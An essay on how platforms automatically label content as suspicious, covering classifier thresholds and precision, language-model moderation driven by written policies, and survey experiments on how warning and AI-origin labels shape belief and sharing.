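# Control over information when platforms automatically label content as suspicious

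## What it means to label content as suspicious, and the argument for concern

Online services mark much of their content as suspicious. Email providers send messages to the spam folder, web browsers cover sites with full-page danger warnings, and social networks tag posts as "misleading" or "AI-generated." Software does most of this sorting because there is far more content than people could read. The services usually don't tell users why they marked something.

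A *suspicion label* is a mark that a platform attaches to an item, a link or an account to tell people, or its own ranking system, that it is doubtful. Some labels are visible, while others exist only as database entries that affect where a post appears, and the author may never learn of them. The *labeller* is whoever decides which items get the mark, whether a company, a state body, a crowd of users, or a service that the reader has chosen. Two parties can also share the job.

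### Labels, removal and demotion

Platforms usually combine labels with other measures, and public debate tends to conflate them. Removal deletes the item. Demotion leaves it up but shows it to fewer people. A warning screen covers the item until the reader clicks through. Account suspension stops the speaker from posting. A label alone does none of these things, though platforms often use one to trigger the others. Facebook told the UK Parliament in 2020 that when an outside fact-checker rated an item false, the company showed it lower in people's feeds, notified those who had shared it, and covered it with a warning label.

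Companies also decide which content to label and which to remove. In February 2021, a Facebook vice-president updated the running post *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (Rosen, 2020) with a list of claims about COVID-19 and vaccines that the company would delete. Fact-checkers could still rate other claims on the subject, and Facebook would label and demote those they found false.

These distinctions bear on how much a reader can resist. Someone who sees a label can decide to disbelieve it. Nobody can disbelieve a demotion they don't know about, and Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) describes such hidden measures as layers of moderation "that escape oversight". (The Initiative brings together technology companies, human-rights groups, academics and investors.)

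### Why "suspicious" is harder to refute than "false"

A label can mean at least four things: that an item is false, misleading, unsafe or made by a machine. A misleading item might be a real photograph of a flood with last year's date cut off. A label marking an item as unsafe, such as a link that steals passwords, has little to do with truth. A label saying that a machine made the item describes only its origin, since a computer-generated weather map may be accurate and a genuine photograph may show a staged scene. Vague wording such as "suspicious" leaves readers to guess which of the four the labeller meant.

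In late November 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of his father watching a football game on television. The image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI companies' image tools add to the pictures they produce, and people asked whether the scene was real. Khanna replied the next day that he had used AI to blur some family photos in the background, and he published the original with those photos blocked out. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's public verification tool found the watermark in the first version but not in the second, which a separate detector rated unlikely to contain AI-generated content.

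The watermark was accurate, since an AI tool had processed the file, but the inference that the scene was invented was wrong. If somebody had called the photograph false, evidence that father and son watched the game would have rebutted the claim. The same evidence can't rebut "possibly synthetic", because the picture could be artificial even if they did watch the game. To clear the picture, Khanna needed an unprocessed original and the willingness to publish it. A photographer who kept only the edited file, or a witness who can't safely release the raw one, has no equivalent reply.

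Platforms' own tags have produced the same confusion for years. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) showed a real photo of an Istanbul street that was tagged after someone removed a speck of dust with an AI tool in Photoshop. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said otherwise. Google updated the tool. The detector's results can also be inconsistent. When The Intercept (2026) ran a picture posted by the White House through it several times, the first result was that Google's AI tools had manipulated the image, and the third was that they had not made it. When such a tool is the only evidence, neither the accuser nor the accused can settle the matter.

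### From spam filters to user-written notes

Platforms first used spam filters and keyword blocklists. They later used hash matching, which finds copies of known items by comparing short digital fingerprints, against child abuse imagery and terrorist material. In a short history of this automation published in 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, writes that these tools always carried risks for free expression but stayed fairly limited in scope for a long time.

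Facebook introduced labels on news stories in December 2016, a few weeks after a US presidential election in which invented stories had spread widely on the platform. *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* (Mosseri, 2016) set out the design. Facebook would use user reports and other signals to send stories to outside fact-checking organisations. If they identified a story as fake, Facebook would flag it as disputed, link to an article explaining why, and warn anyone about to share it. The story might also appear lower in the feed, and nobody could turn it into an advertisement. Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, wrote that the company "cannot become arbiters of truth". In practice, Facebook and the fact-checkers divided the work of labelling. The fact-checkers chose and rated claims by their own editorial standards, as PolitiFact, one of the American partners, later described, while Facebook decided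 which stories to show them and how a bad rating would affect a post.

Facebook then automated the copying of fact-checkers' verdicts. *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) explains that once a fact-checker had rated an image false, a neural network searched for near-duplicates and the system applied the same warning to each. It ran on every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, making billions of checks a day. In April 2020, about 7,500 fact-checking articles led to warnings on about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content, an average of more than 6,000 per article. The paper acknowledges that matching is difficult and shows an image almost identical to the debunked ones but with a banner that contains no misinformation, so matching it would be a mistake.

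When platforms sent their reviewers home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, YouTube, Twitter and Facebook also relied on automated tools and admitted that this might cause errors, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus* report. Twitter promised that software would not permanently ban any account without a human review. YouTube warned that it might remove some videos that broke no rule, and that appeals would take longer, as Central Florida Public Media (2020) reported. EFF argued at the time that such measures should be temporary, but its 2026 history describes them as the norm.

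In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would drop its outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write and rate corrective notes instead. OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) noted that the company was following Elon Musk, whose platform X already ran such a system, called Community Notes. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote after the change, according to Mantzarlis's *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026). By then Meta had also begun testing notes in sixteen Latin American countries, possibly as a replacement for the fact-checkers there. Its Oversight Board, the panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, asked Meta to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community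 Notes* (2026).

So within nine years one company built a labelling system of enormous reach, automated it, and dismantled the American part of it by announcement.

### Where the worry comes from

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) briefly raised this concern early on in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI threats by 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other institutions. They note that content filters could serve "to bury fake news or manipulate public opinion", and that whether the use is legitimate may be a question of degree. Authoritarian states can direct the filtering themselves, while democratic governments have limited legal power to do so. In democracies, the same tools "simply reside in the hands of corporations", which could sway opinion by demoting or promoting content without censoring anything.

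Brundage and colleagues give two examples: Google's parent company had said it would demote two Russian state outlets, RT and Sputnik, and Facebook had altered the feeds of more than half a million users to study the effect on their moods. Neither comes close to proving the larger fear about control over information, since Google's chairman announced the demotion publicly and the change in mood was modest. They do show that companies could make such adjustments and were willing to. Brundage and colleagues also left the wider question of concentrated power outside their scope, but noted that some participants in the workshop behind the survey considered it the biggest threat from AI.

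The Global Network Initiative restated the concern in November 2025, with more focus on labels and demotion. Its article summarises a call among members, so it offers informed opinion but no measurements. According to the article, as automated systems grow, they "concentrate power over what is seen". The participants worried in particular that a government could quietly influence moderation by supplying standards or expectations that a company then encodes in its system, without ordering action against any given post. The language models that moderation teams are adopting make such standards quick to change. Participants also thought automated tools were weakest on problems like misinformation, where the answer depends on facts outside the post.

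### The argument in four premises

Put together, these concerns make an argument with four premises.

1. Automation lets a platform mark everything it carries, by a standard that the platform sets and can change.
2. Marks change what people see and what they believe.
3. Few parties decide what gets marked, and outsiders can hardly check their decisions.
4. Those parties, or governments that can press them, have motives for *misuse*: applying labels for a purpose, or by a standard, other than the one they state in public.

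Therefore the systems are dangerous unless something checks them.

The conclusion is about the danger of misuse, so a person could accept it and still think that no platform has misused a label so far, just as one can want an auditor for an honest treasurer. A long list of wrongly labelled photographs would not establish this danger, because careless labelling calls for better software, not the limits on whoever runs it that misuse would call for. The following sections examine each premise, since each is open to some doubt.

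"Everything" in the first premise is an overstatement. Columbia Journalism Review found 23 instances of a meme about a murdered Chicago teenager that Facebook's matching had failed to connect with an existing Associated Press fact-check. The part about changing the standard has better support. Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to its deletion list in February 2021 and removed it that May, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin. Facebook made this reasonable correction with one paragraph in a blog post.

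As evidence for the second premise, companies favour the figure that 95 percent of the time, people who saw Facebook's warnings did not go on to view the content. We can't tell how much of that the warnings caused without knowing how many people would have skipped the same posts unlabelled. The figure also doesn't measure what people came to believe.

The third premise makes two claims, and one can be true without the other. People might worry less about a single labeller whose every decision was public and open to appeal than about ten labellers who all relied on the same secret list.

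Political pressure can lead platforms to remove labels as well as add them. Reporters asked Donald Trump, then president-elect, whether Meta had decided to drop fact-checkers because of his past threats against its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. "Probably," he said, OPB reported. His answer is evidence that he thought his threats had probably influenced the decision, but much weaker evidence of why Zuckerberg acted.

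The main counter-position accepts much of this argument but disputes the comparison with an unlabeled feed. It holds that labels add information, and that a feed without them is not neutral because it gives influence to whoever manipulates best. Its defenders can cite a case from the summer of 2026, when a fabricated image of Senator Mitch McConnell circulated during his long absence from public view after a hospital stay. According to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, the watermark survived screenshots and reposting and exposed the fake. They can also cite the false posts that go unmarked when a platform labels less. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that user notes on Instagram covered just 3 percent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. The gap is wide, though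 the sample comes from a single site.

Spam filtering is the strongest case for automatic labeling by large platforms. Brundage and colleagues say that filters at the big email providers have made spam less of a problem than it would otherwise be, and they attribute the quality of Google's filter to the amount of user data that passes through it. In this case, the concentration criticized in the third premise is part of what makes the label good. Brundage and colleagues add that concentration also increases the harm if someone compromises the central system.

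## How automated systems decide what is suspicious

Under the first premise, a platform can freely mark posts by its own standard. How freely it can do so depends on what happens after a post is published and before it is labeled.

### One post, step by step

To decide whether a post is suspicious, a platform's software first gathers signals from the post itself, such as its words, image and any link, and from its context, such as the account's age, how quickly it posts and whether users have reported it. An account's behaviour can matter more than the content of its posts. When Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, in October 2026, a company vice-president first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting (Wallace, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, 2026).

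Hash matching comes next. The fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short string of bits, computed so that similar pictures get similar strings. The software counts the positions at which the photograph's string differs from each string on the list of known items, and treats a small enough difference as a match. If the list includes a debunked copy of the flood picture, the new post gets the same verdict, and so may a post that shares the picture to expose the hoax. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Spotify, reports that early tools needed exact matches and that people got round them with minor alterations. Allowing a bigger difference catches more altered copies, but also more innocent lookalikes.

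If nothing on the lists matches, the post goes to a classifier, a program that engineers have fitted to reproduce human judgements on thousands of examples labelled according to the company's guidelines. The classifier gives each new post a score, such as 0.83, and the company decides what each range of scores will trigger. To use invented cut-offs, it might delete everything above 0.98, label and demote posts between 0.9 and 0.98, send those between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of triage on large platforms and notes that companies often do not disclose the data they use to set their thresholds.

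Human review is a weaker check on these systems than it sounds. Companies generally write rigid rules for frontline staff so that thousands of reviewers will reach the same answer, and Chakrabarti and colleagues say that these reviewers mostly may not use discretion. A reviewer can notice that the classifier misread the flood caption, but has no authority to reject the rule about captions.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

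Most posts break no rule, and that has a large effect on how often a mark is right. Take 1 billion posts, of which 0.1 percent (1 million) break a rule, and a system that catches 90 percent of those. It rightly marks 900,000 posts. Suppose that it also marks 1 percent of the acceptable posts, its *false positive rate*. There are 999 million acceptable posts, so it wrongly marks 9,990,000. Only about 8 percent of all the marked posts deserved their mark. That share is the system's *precision*:

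precision = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of posts that break the rule, c is the share of those that the system catches, and f is the false positive rate, the share of acceptable posts that the system marks by mistake. When f is 1 percent, eleven out of twelve marks are wrong. If f falls to 0.01 percent, the number of wrong marks drops to 99,900 and precision, the share of marks that are correct, rises to about 90 percent.

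The 0.1 percent is realistic for some rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and that of violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21 percent. Prevalence is measured in views, not posts, so the comparison is rough. The report gives precision across all rules as around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram.

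An error rate of nearly one in ten is better than the first case above, but it still produces many mistakes when the volume is large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that hundreds of billions of items were produced on the two services that quarter, and that the company removed less than 0.1 percent of them by mistake. For every hundred billion items, that could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals.

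Meta's method of measuring precision also limits what the figure can show. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people review a sample of the items the company acted on and judge them by its own policies. A biased rule would therefore score 100 percent if it were enforced accurately. Meta publishes a single global estimate for each platform, so precision in contested categories could be much lower if easy categories make up a large share of the total. The measurements also change for reasons unrelated to what users post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in how the company trains reviewers, and reports a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

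### What moving the threshold does to different speakers

The two cases in the calculation describe different classifiers, since both catch 90 percent of violations. With a single classifier, a company can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. With a higher threshold, the system wrongly flags fewer acceptable posts but misses more violations, and the harm from these errors is not spread evenly.

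An invented example, in which scores follow a bell curve, shows why. Acceptable posts in a dialect poorly covered by the training examples score half a standard deviation higher than other acceptable posts, because the classifier mistakes unfamiliar phrasing for abuse. Rule-breaking posts in a language with few training examples score one standard deviation lower than other rule-breaking posts, because the classifier misses the insults. For most speakers, the low and high thresholds below produce the false positive rates used earlier, 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

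| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts wrongly marked, per million, most speakers | 10,000 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly marked, per million, dialect speakers | 34,000 | 640 |
| Rule-breaking posts caught, well-covered languages | 99.6% | 90% |
| Rule-breaking posts caught, poorly covered language | 95% | 61% |

The higher threshold makes wrong marks less likely for everyone who writes acceptable posts, but dialect speakers' risk goes from about three times that of other people to about six times. Targets of abuse in the poorly covered language lose far more protection than anyone else. A company could accurately report the overall fall in mistakes without mentioning either effect.

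*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) cites research in which hate-speech detectors disproportionately marked tweets in African American English as toxic and made similar errors on statements such as "I am gay". Better training data can reduce such errors. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes how Sony PlayStation used language models to write additional examples that balanced toxic and benign mentions of particular groups. This reduced false positives for minority communities without causing the classifiers to miss more abuse.

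Meta made a trade-off of its own in January 2025, when it confined most of its proactive enforcement to illegal content and severe violations and chose to rely more on users to report lesser ones. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, with violating content "largely unchanged for most problem areas". The trade publication Social Media Today objected that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes, and pointed out that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20 percent. Later that year Meta reported more bullying on Facebook, though it again attributed this largely to reviewer training. Both sides may be right, since nobody can tell from the drop in mistakes who wrote the posts that now stay up.

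### Rules written as instructions to a language model

To change the standard, a company used to have to rewrite its guidelines, have people relabel examples, and retrain the classifier. Palla and colleagues describe a shortcut called *policy-as-prompt*, in which the company gives a large language model the written rule and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the rule. Neumann, Turk and colleagues note in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) that a platform could then change its moderation by editing a sentence, with no retraining.

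A policy prompt might read, "Mark posts that contradict official advice on vaccines, except posts that quote a claim in order to criticise it." If an employee deletes the exception, the platform immediately starts marking critics' posts along with believers' posts in every country where it uses that prompt. Facebook disclosed the 2021 reversal of its rule on the origin of the coronavirus in a blog post, but a platform can edit a prompt without leaving any public trace.

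CoPE, a model that Chakrabarti and colleagues released in December 2025, is meant to apply the policy it is given instead of a general sense of what is offensive. Its two lead developers, Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner, both worked at Facebook and now run a company that sells moderation tools. They wrote many versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, and trained the model on the same posts with correct answers that depended on the version. Because a post could violate one version and be fine under another, the model could succeed only by using the text of the policy. They call this method *contradictory example training*.

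On hate speech, CoPE scored 91 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of violations caught, against 87 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. On harassment, it scored 73 percent against GPT-4o's 30. It runs on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, which makes it cheap enough for small communities to enforce their own rules, one of its developers' aims. But they also say that the training doesn't depend on whether a policy is wise. The model would therefore apply a censor's rules as faithfully as a gardening forum's.

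Policy prompts don't give their writers complete control, however. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 user requests to generate music playlists, which moderators had already sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. They rephrased the policy in several ways while keeping its meaning almost the same. Bullet points and sections gave the best accuracy, and a wordy version gave the worst. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise one scored 78.90 and 78.97 percent overall, but the model classified some of the same requests differently under each. Someone who edits only the punctuation can therefore change which posts get marked without meaning to change the policy. An outsider who notices a new pattern of labels can't tell whether the change was deliberate. Palla and colleagues recommend that companies log every change to a prompt and the reason for it.

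Neumann, Turk and colleagues add that the platform's rule is only one layer of instructions, ranked below those of the model's developer. Parts of the rule may therefore have no effect.

### Where control sits

According to Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 American election season, while Twitter said it had labelled 300,000. Facebook was much bigger than Twitter, but not 600 times bigger, so the rest of the difference must come from the companies' choices about what to look for and when to act.

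The most visible choice in automated labeling is the wording of the rule, and companies publish at least a general version of it. A trained classifier depends just as much on its example labels, which stay inside the company. Newer systems can also receive past decisions when they judge a post. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this in October with two models, Jev and Laya, which take written rules and return a choice and its probability. Adding similar past cases generally made Jev more accurate, but with Laya it often changed only how many posts were marked, without making the model better at telling good posts from bad. Whoever picks the past cases can therefore raise or lower the number of marked posts without changing the rule.

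A platform company sets how high a post's confidence score must be before the system acts, and it chooses the action for each score. It can replace a visible warning with an unannounced cut in the post's reach by changing only the action.

Companies also keep lists of accounts that get different treatment. Meta has long given posts from selected accounts an extra review before it acts on them, under a programme called cross-check. In October 2026 it told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, Wallace reports. That is a sensible precaution in an election, but a local campaigner whose account is wrongly restricted has no such promise.

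Replacing the language model can change verdicts even if the rule's wording stays the same. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

### Why misleading posts are harder to detect than nudity

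An automated system can look for nudity in the image itself, but recognizing a misleading post may require outside evidence. For example, a post about a flood might have a genuine photograph and an ordinary caption but mislead because the photograph is from last year, which the system could confirm only by finding something like an old newspaper report. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour divide the automated search for misinformation into three tasks: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence about them, and giving a verdict. Errors accumulate across these tasks. If each succeeded 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would succeed about 73 percent of the time.

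Because retrieving evidence is slow, developers have also used faster signals, including a post's writing style, how it spreads and the credibility of its source. These can be useful, but they don't establish whether a claim is true. An obscure account that excitedly reports a real dam failure looks much like one that invents it, and for the first few hours there may be no reliable report to check either against.

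Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left this problem out of CoPE. They limited its policies to information in the text and excluded any rule that would require the model to assess whether a claim is true or what the author intended. Its high scores are therefore not evidence that software can spot misleading posts equally well. Other developers do attempt the whole chain, and liars can exploit their systems. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, describe how somebody could keep rewording a false claim until the system returned "true", and then publish that verdict as an endorsement.

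### Do models follow the rule they are given?

A model can score well on standard benchmarks without applying the rule it was given. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (September 2026), Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four collections of posts and chat messages. They gave each model one of three narrow criteria at a time: offensive wording, the author's hostile intent, or whether the text contains usable instructions for doing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows hostile intent but contains no instructions, so it should be marked unsafe for intent but not for instructions. Meta's older Llama 3.1 marked it unsafe on both.

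When the criteria for intent and instructions called for opposite answers, no model got both right in more than 53 percent of cases on any collection. On the chat messages, the figures ranged from 6 to 17 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The models also too often marked crude language when the criterion excused mild or joking uses. On a collection of public comments, GPT-5.2 judged hostile intent with 91 percent accuracy but caught only a third of the hostile posts. Its accuracy could be high despite these misses because hostile posts were rare in that collection.

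There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from scores given by another model, GPT-4.1, although the majority view of five human annotators matched those answers in 82 to 98 percent of a sample, depending on the criterion. The tested models are also older than the best ones now on sale, which may do better. Simple changes can reduce some of the weaknesses. Bernard reports that Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University found that models confused quoting a view to oppose it with holding that view in at least 15 to 20 percent of cases, but that asking them to reason step by step reduced these errors substantially.

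On this evidence, a company or government that wanted to bury one side's claims couldn't rely on a sentence in a prompt to do it precisely, but it could plausibly blame the results on the model.

Less is known about how well these systems work in languages other than English. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English, although the model it builds on supports several languages. Willner lists performance across languages and cultures among the questions that still need research. Neumann, Turk and colleagues say weaker results on non-English text are one reason platforms had not yet widely let such models moderate on their own, but they expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

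### How much platforms have handed over

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors, but would switch only where the new systems consistently did better than its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified these as tools built on large language models. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had noticed. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. The examples Meta chose all concern scams, impersonation and sexual content, and none involves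 a disputed claim about politics or health.

Wallace, citing the Financial Times, reports that by June language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, and that the company aimed for 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, took the target to cover virtually all decisions about posts and advertisements, but heise and Wallace limit it to certain types of content. Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

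The 13 percent drop in errors that Meta reports is an average, so it could hide worse results for some people. Suppose that human reviewers get 10 percent of decisions wrong in every language. Models then cut this to 8 percent in the languages that account for nine-tenths of the reviews, but raise it to 15 percent in the rest. The overall error rate falls to 8.7 percent, which is 13 percent fewer errors, but speakers of the remaining languages face 50 percent more mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Meta's published figure. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but it has not published accuracy for each language. The average also doesn't separate errors by topic or political side, so it can't show whether the labelling is slanted.

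In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, reported that other platforms besides Meta had also disclosed little about how their automated and crowdsourced systems work or how they test them. The institute, as quoted by Wallace, said that relying on these systems as the main form of oversight during a fast-moving election "remains an untested proposition". At the time, the American midterms were weeks away and Brazil was in the middle of a presidential contest.

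X is testing automatic tags for posts made with AI. Michael O'Herlihy, its head of brand safety, showed examples at a conference in New York on 10 November 2026, according to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026). The tags show why a post was marked and how its author used AI, and authors can dispute them. Such a tag on Ro Khanna's football photograph could have shown that AI had blurred part of the background, which would have prevented most of the suspicion. X hopes to train the system on authors' objections, so its errors should fall fastest for people who complain. The system won't learn from the cases of people who never notice the tag or don't write well enough in the right language to contest it.

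## What labels do to belief, sharing and reach

The second premise is that labels change what people see and what they believe, which are separate effects. Readers who notice a label may believe the post less, or may believe it and still decide not to share it. The platform may also use the label to show the post to fewer people, whatever readers think of it. Almost all the evidence about belief comes from survey experiments, in which people judge posts shown in a questionnaire. Evidence about reach has to come from real platforms, and there is much less of it.

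### Accurate warnings on false posts

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed research on warnings that platforms attach to posts that fact-checkers have found inaccurate. They concluded that these warnings generally reduce belief and sharing, across party lines. According to Maldita.es (2024), a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an interest in the result, the review found that warnings reduced belief by 13 to 35 percent and intention to share by 25 to 46 percent.

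Many Americans, particularly on the right, distrust fact-checkers, so a warning from one might do nothing or even backfire. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments in which Martel and Rand tested this on 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant judged a mix of 12 to 36 true and false headlines, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. In ten experiments participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and in the other eleven they said how likely they were to share them.

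The warnings reduced belief in the false headlines by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.6 percent. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 percent. If we treat the ratings as shares of people, a false headline that would have convinced 30 readers in 100 would convince about 22 with a warning, or about 26 if the readers have little trust in fact-checkers.

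Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why distrustful people respond to labels, including that they may fear for their reputation if they share a publicly labelled post. If so, a label can stop people from sharing a post even if they don't believe it is false or trust the labeller.

The effect of a warning's source is less clear. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to the platform, other users, fact-checkers and AI among 2,049 people, and the AI warnings lowered trust in false items modestly more than the others did. Earlier studies of this question had disagreed with one another. Explanations seem to help. In the survey experiment *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated the trustworthiness of a bare expert flag at 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of a user-written note giving reasons at 0.63. Trump supporters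 rated the notes lower (0.58) than Biden supporters did (0.68).

Some experiments have found no effect from warning labels. Bingbing Zhang, of the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter warning on a false post about immigration, and neither directly affected how credible people found the post or whether they intended to share it.

Survey answers may also differ from what people do on a real platform. The closest thing to a check is Meta's figure, repeated by Maldita.es in *Fact-checking works*, that at least 53 percent of European users who are about to share a debunked post on Facebook or Instagram give up when the warning appears. This figure measures real behaviour, but like Facebook's 95 percent figure, it has no comparison group.

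### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A platform can label an image because AI generated it or because it is likely to mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one real social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post and then, after an unrelated task, rated how much they believed what it implied.

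In the first experiment, in October 2023, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves a typical reader from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. "False" lowered belief by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. Every label reduced sharing except "AI-Generated", where the change of 0.04 could be due to chance.

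The second experiment, in December 2023, systematically varied the labels' wording. A label that mentioned AI and also warned that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move the typical reader to about the 37th percentile of belief. Each statement lowered belief on its own, and combining them added nothing beyond their separate effects. The effects on sharing were smaller than in the first experiment, and many could not be distinguished from chance.

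Readers treat an origin label as a reason to doubt a post. A company that uses one to avoid judging truth therefore still lowers belief in the post, even though it can correctly say that it has expressed no view on whether the post is true.

### What a wrong label does

All the posts in those experiments deserved some suspicion. The danger of misuse depends on what happens when the labeller marks an item that doesn't deserve it.

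Freeze and colleagues (2021), in *Fake Claims of Fake News*, tested warnings that people received after reading a news story. Valid warnings helped readers discard false details, but only weakly. When the researchers wrongly warned people about accurate news, readers found it less credible and remembered it less well, which is known as the *tainted truth effect*. Readers who need warnings can't tell which ones are wrong.

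Labels about AI show the same pattern. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a 2024 paper by Altay and Gilardi, found that the label made headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or written by a person. Readers assumed that a machine had produced the whole story without supervision. The AI label had about a third of the effect of a "false" label on false headlines, which lowered ratings by 0.56 points.

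The most careful estimate of the effect of labeling an ordinary news article comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The study drew 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses, while most earlier studies used volunteers. All the participants read an article about universal basic income laid out like a BBC News page, and half saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. Those who saw the line rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy. The label did not change their support for the policy or their general worry about misinformation.

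The label made people doubt the article but not the idea. That is somewhat reassuring, but lower interest also means that fewer people look further into a subject that a labeller would like them to ignore. The size of the effect may have changed since the fieldwork in mid-2024. Only 58 percent of the British public had heard of ChatGPT then, and participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI penalised the labelled article less.

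### What readers infer from a missing label

Labels also affect the posts that don't carry them. A reader who sees warnings on some posts may assume that somebody has checked the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this inference in *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 people judged accuracy, and in the second, 1,568 people decided what to share.

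MIT News reported that participants would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines when no headlines had labels. When the researchers labeled some of the false headlines, the rate fell to 16.1 percent for the labeled ones and rose to 36.2 percent for the unlabeled ones.

Warnings reduced the sharing of marked false headlines by 13.7 percentage points but increased the sharing of unmarked ones by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed the same however many false posts carried warnings, labels would reduce the total sharing of falsehoods only after they covered about 32 percent of them. In Mantzarlis's sample, user notes on Instagram covered 3 percent. The assumption probably overstates the harm at such low coverage, because people who rarely see warnings have little reason to read anything into their absence. Still, a platform can't assume that a few accurate labels will reduce the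 sharing of falsehoods overall.

David Rand, a co-author of the paper, told MIT News that the inference is "perfectly rational", since an unmarked story may have been verified or may not have been checked at all. (A later section works through the mathematics of this inference.) When he and his colleagues added "true" labels to some true stories, the effect disappeared. This is a good remedy for readers, but it gives the labeller more power, because the labeller must now certify what is true as well as what is false.

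The implied truth effect may be the most useful tool for someone who wants to misuse labels. A labeller who marks only one party's false posts lowers belief in those posts and raises belief in the other party's unlabelled false posts. Every label would be accurate, so the labeller would get a perfect score in an audit of precision.

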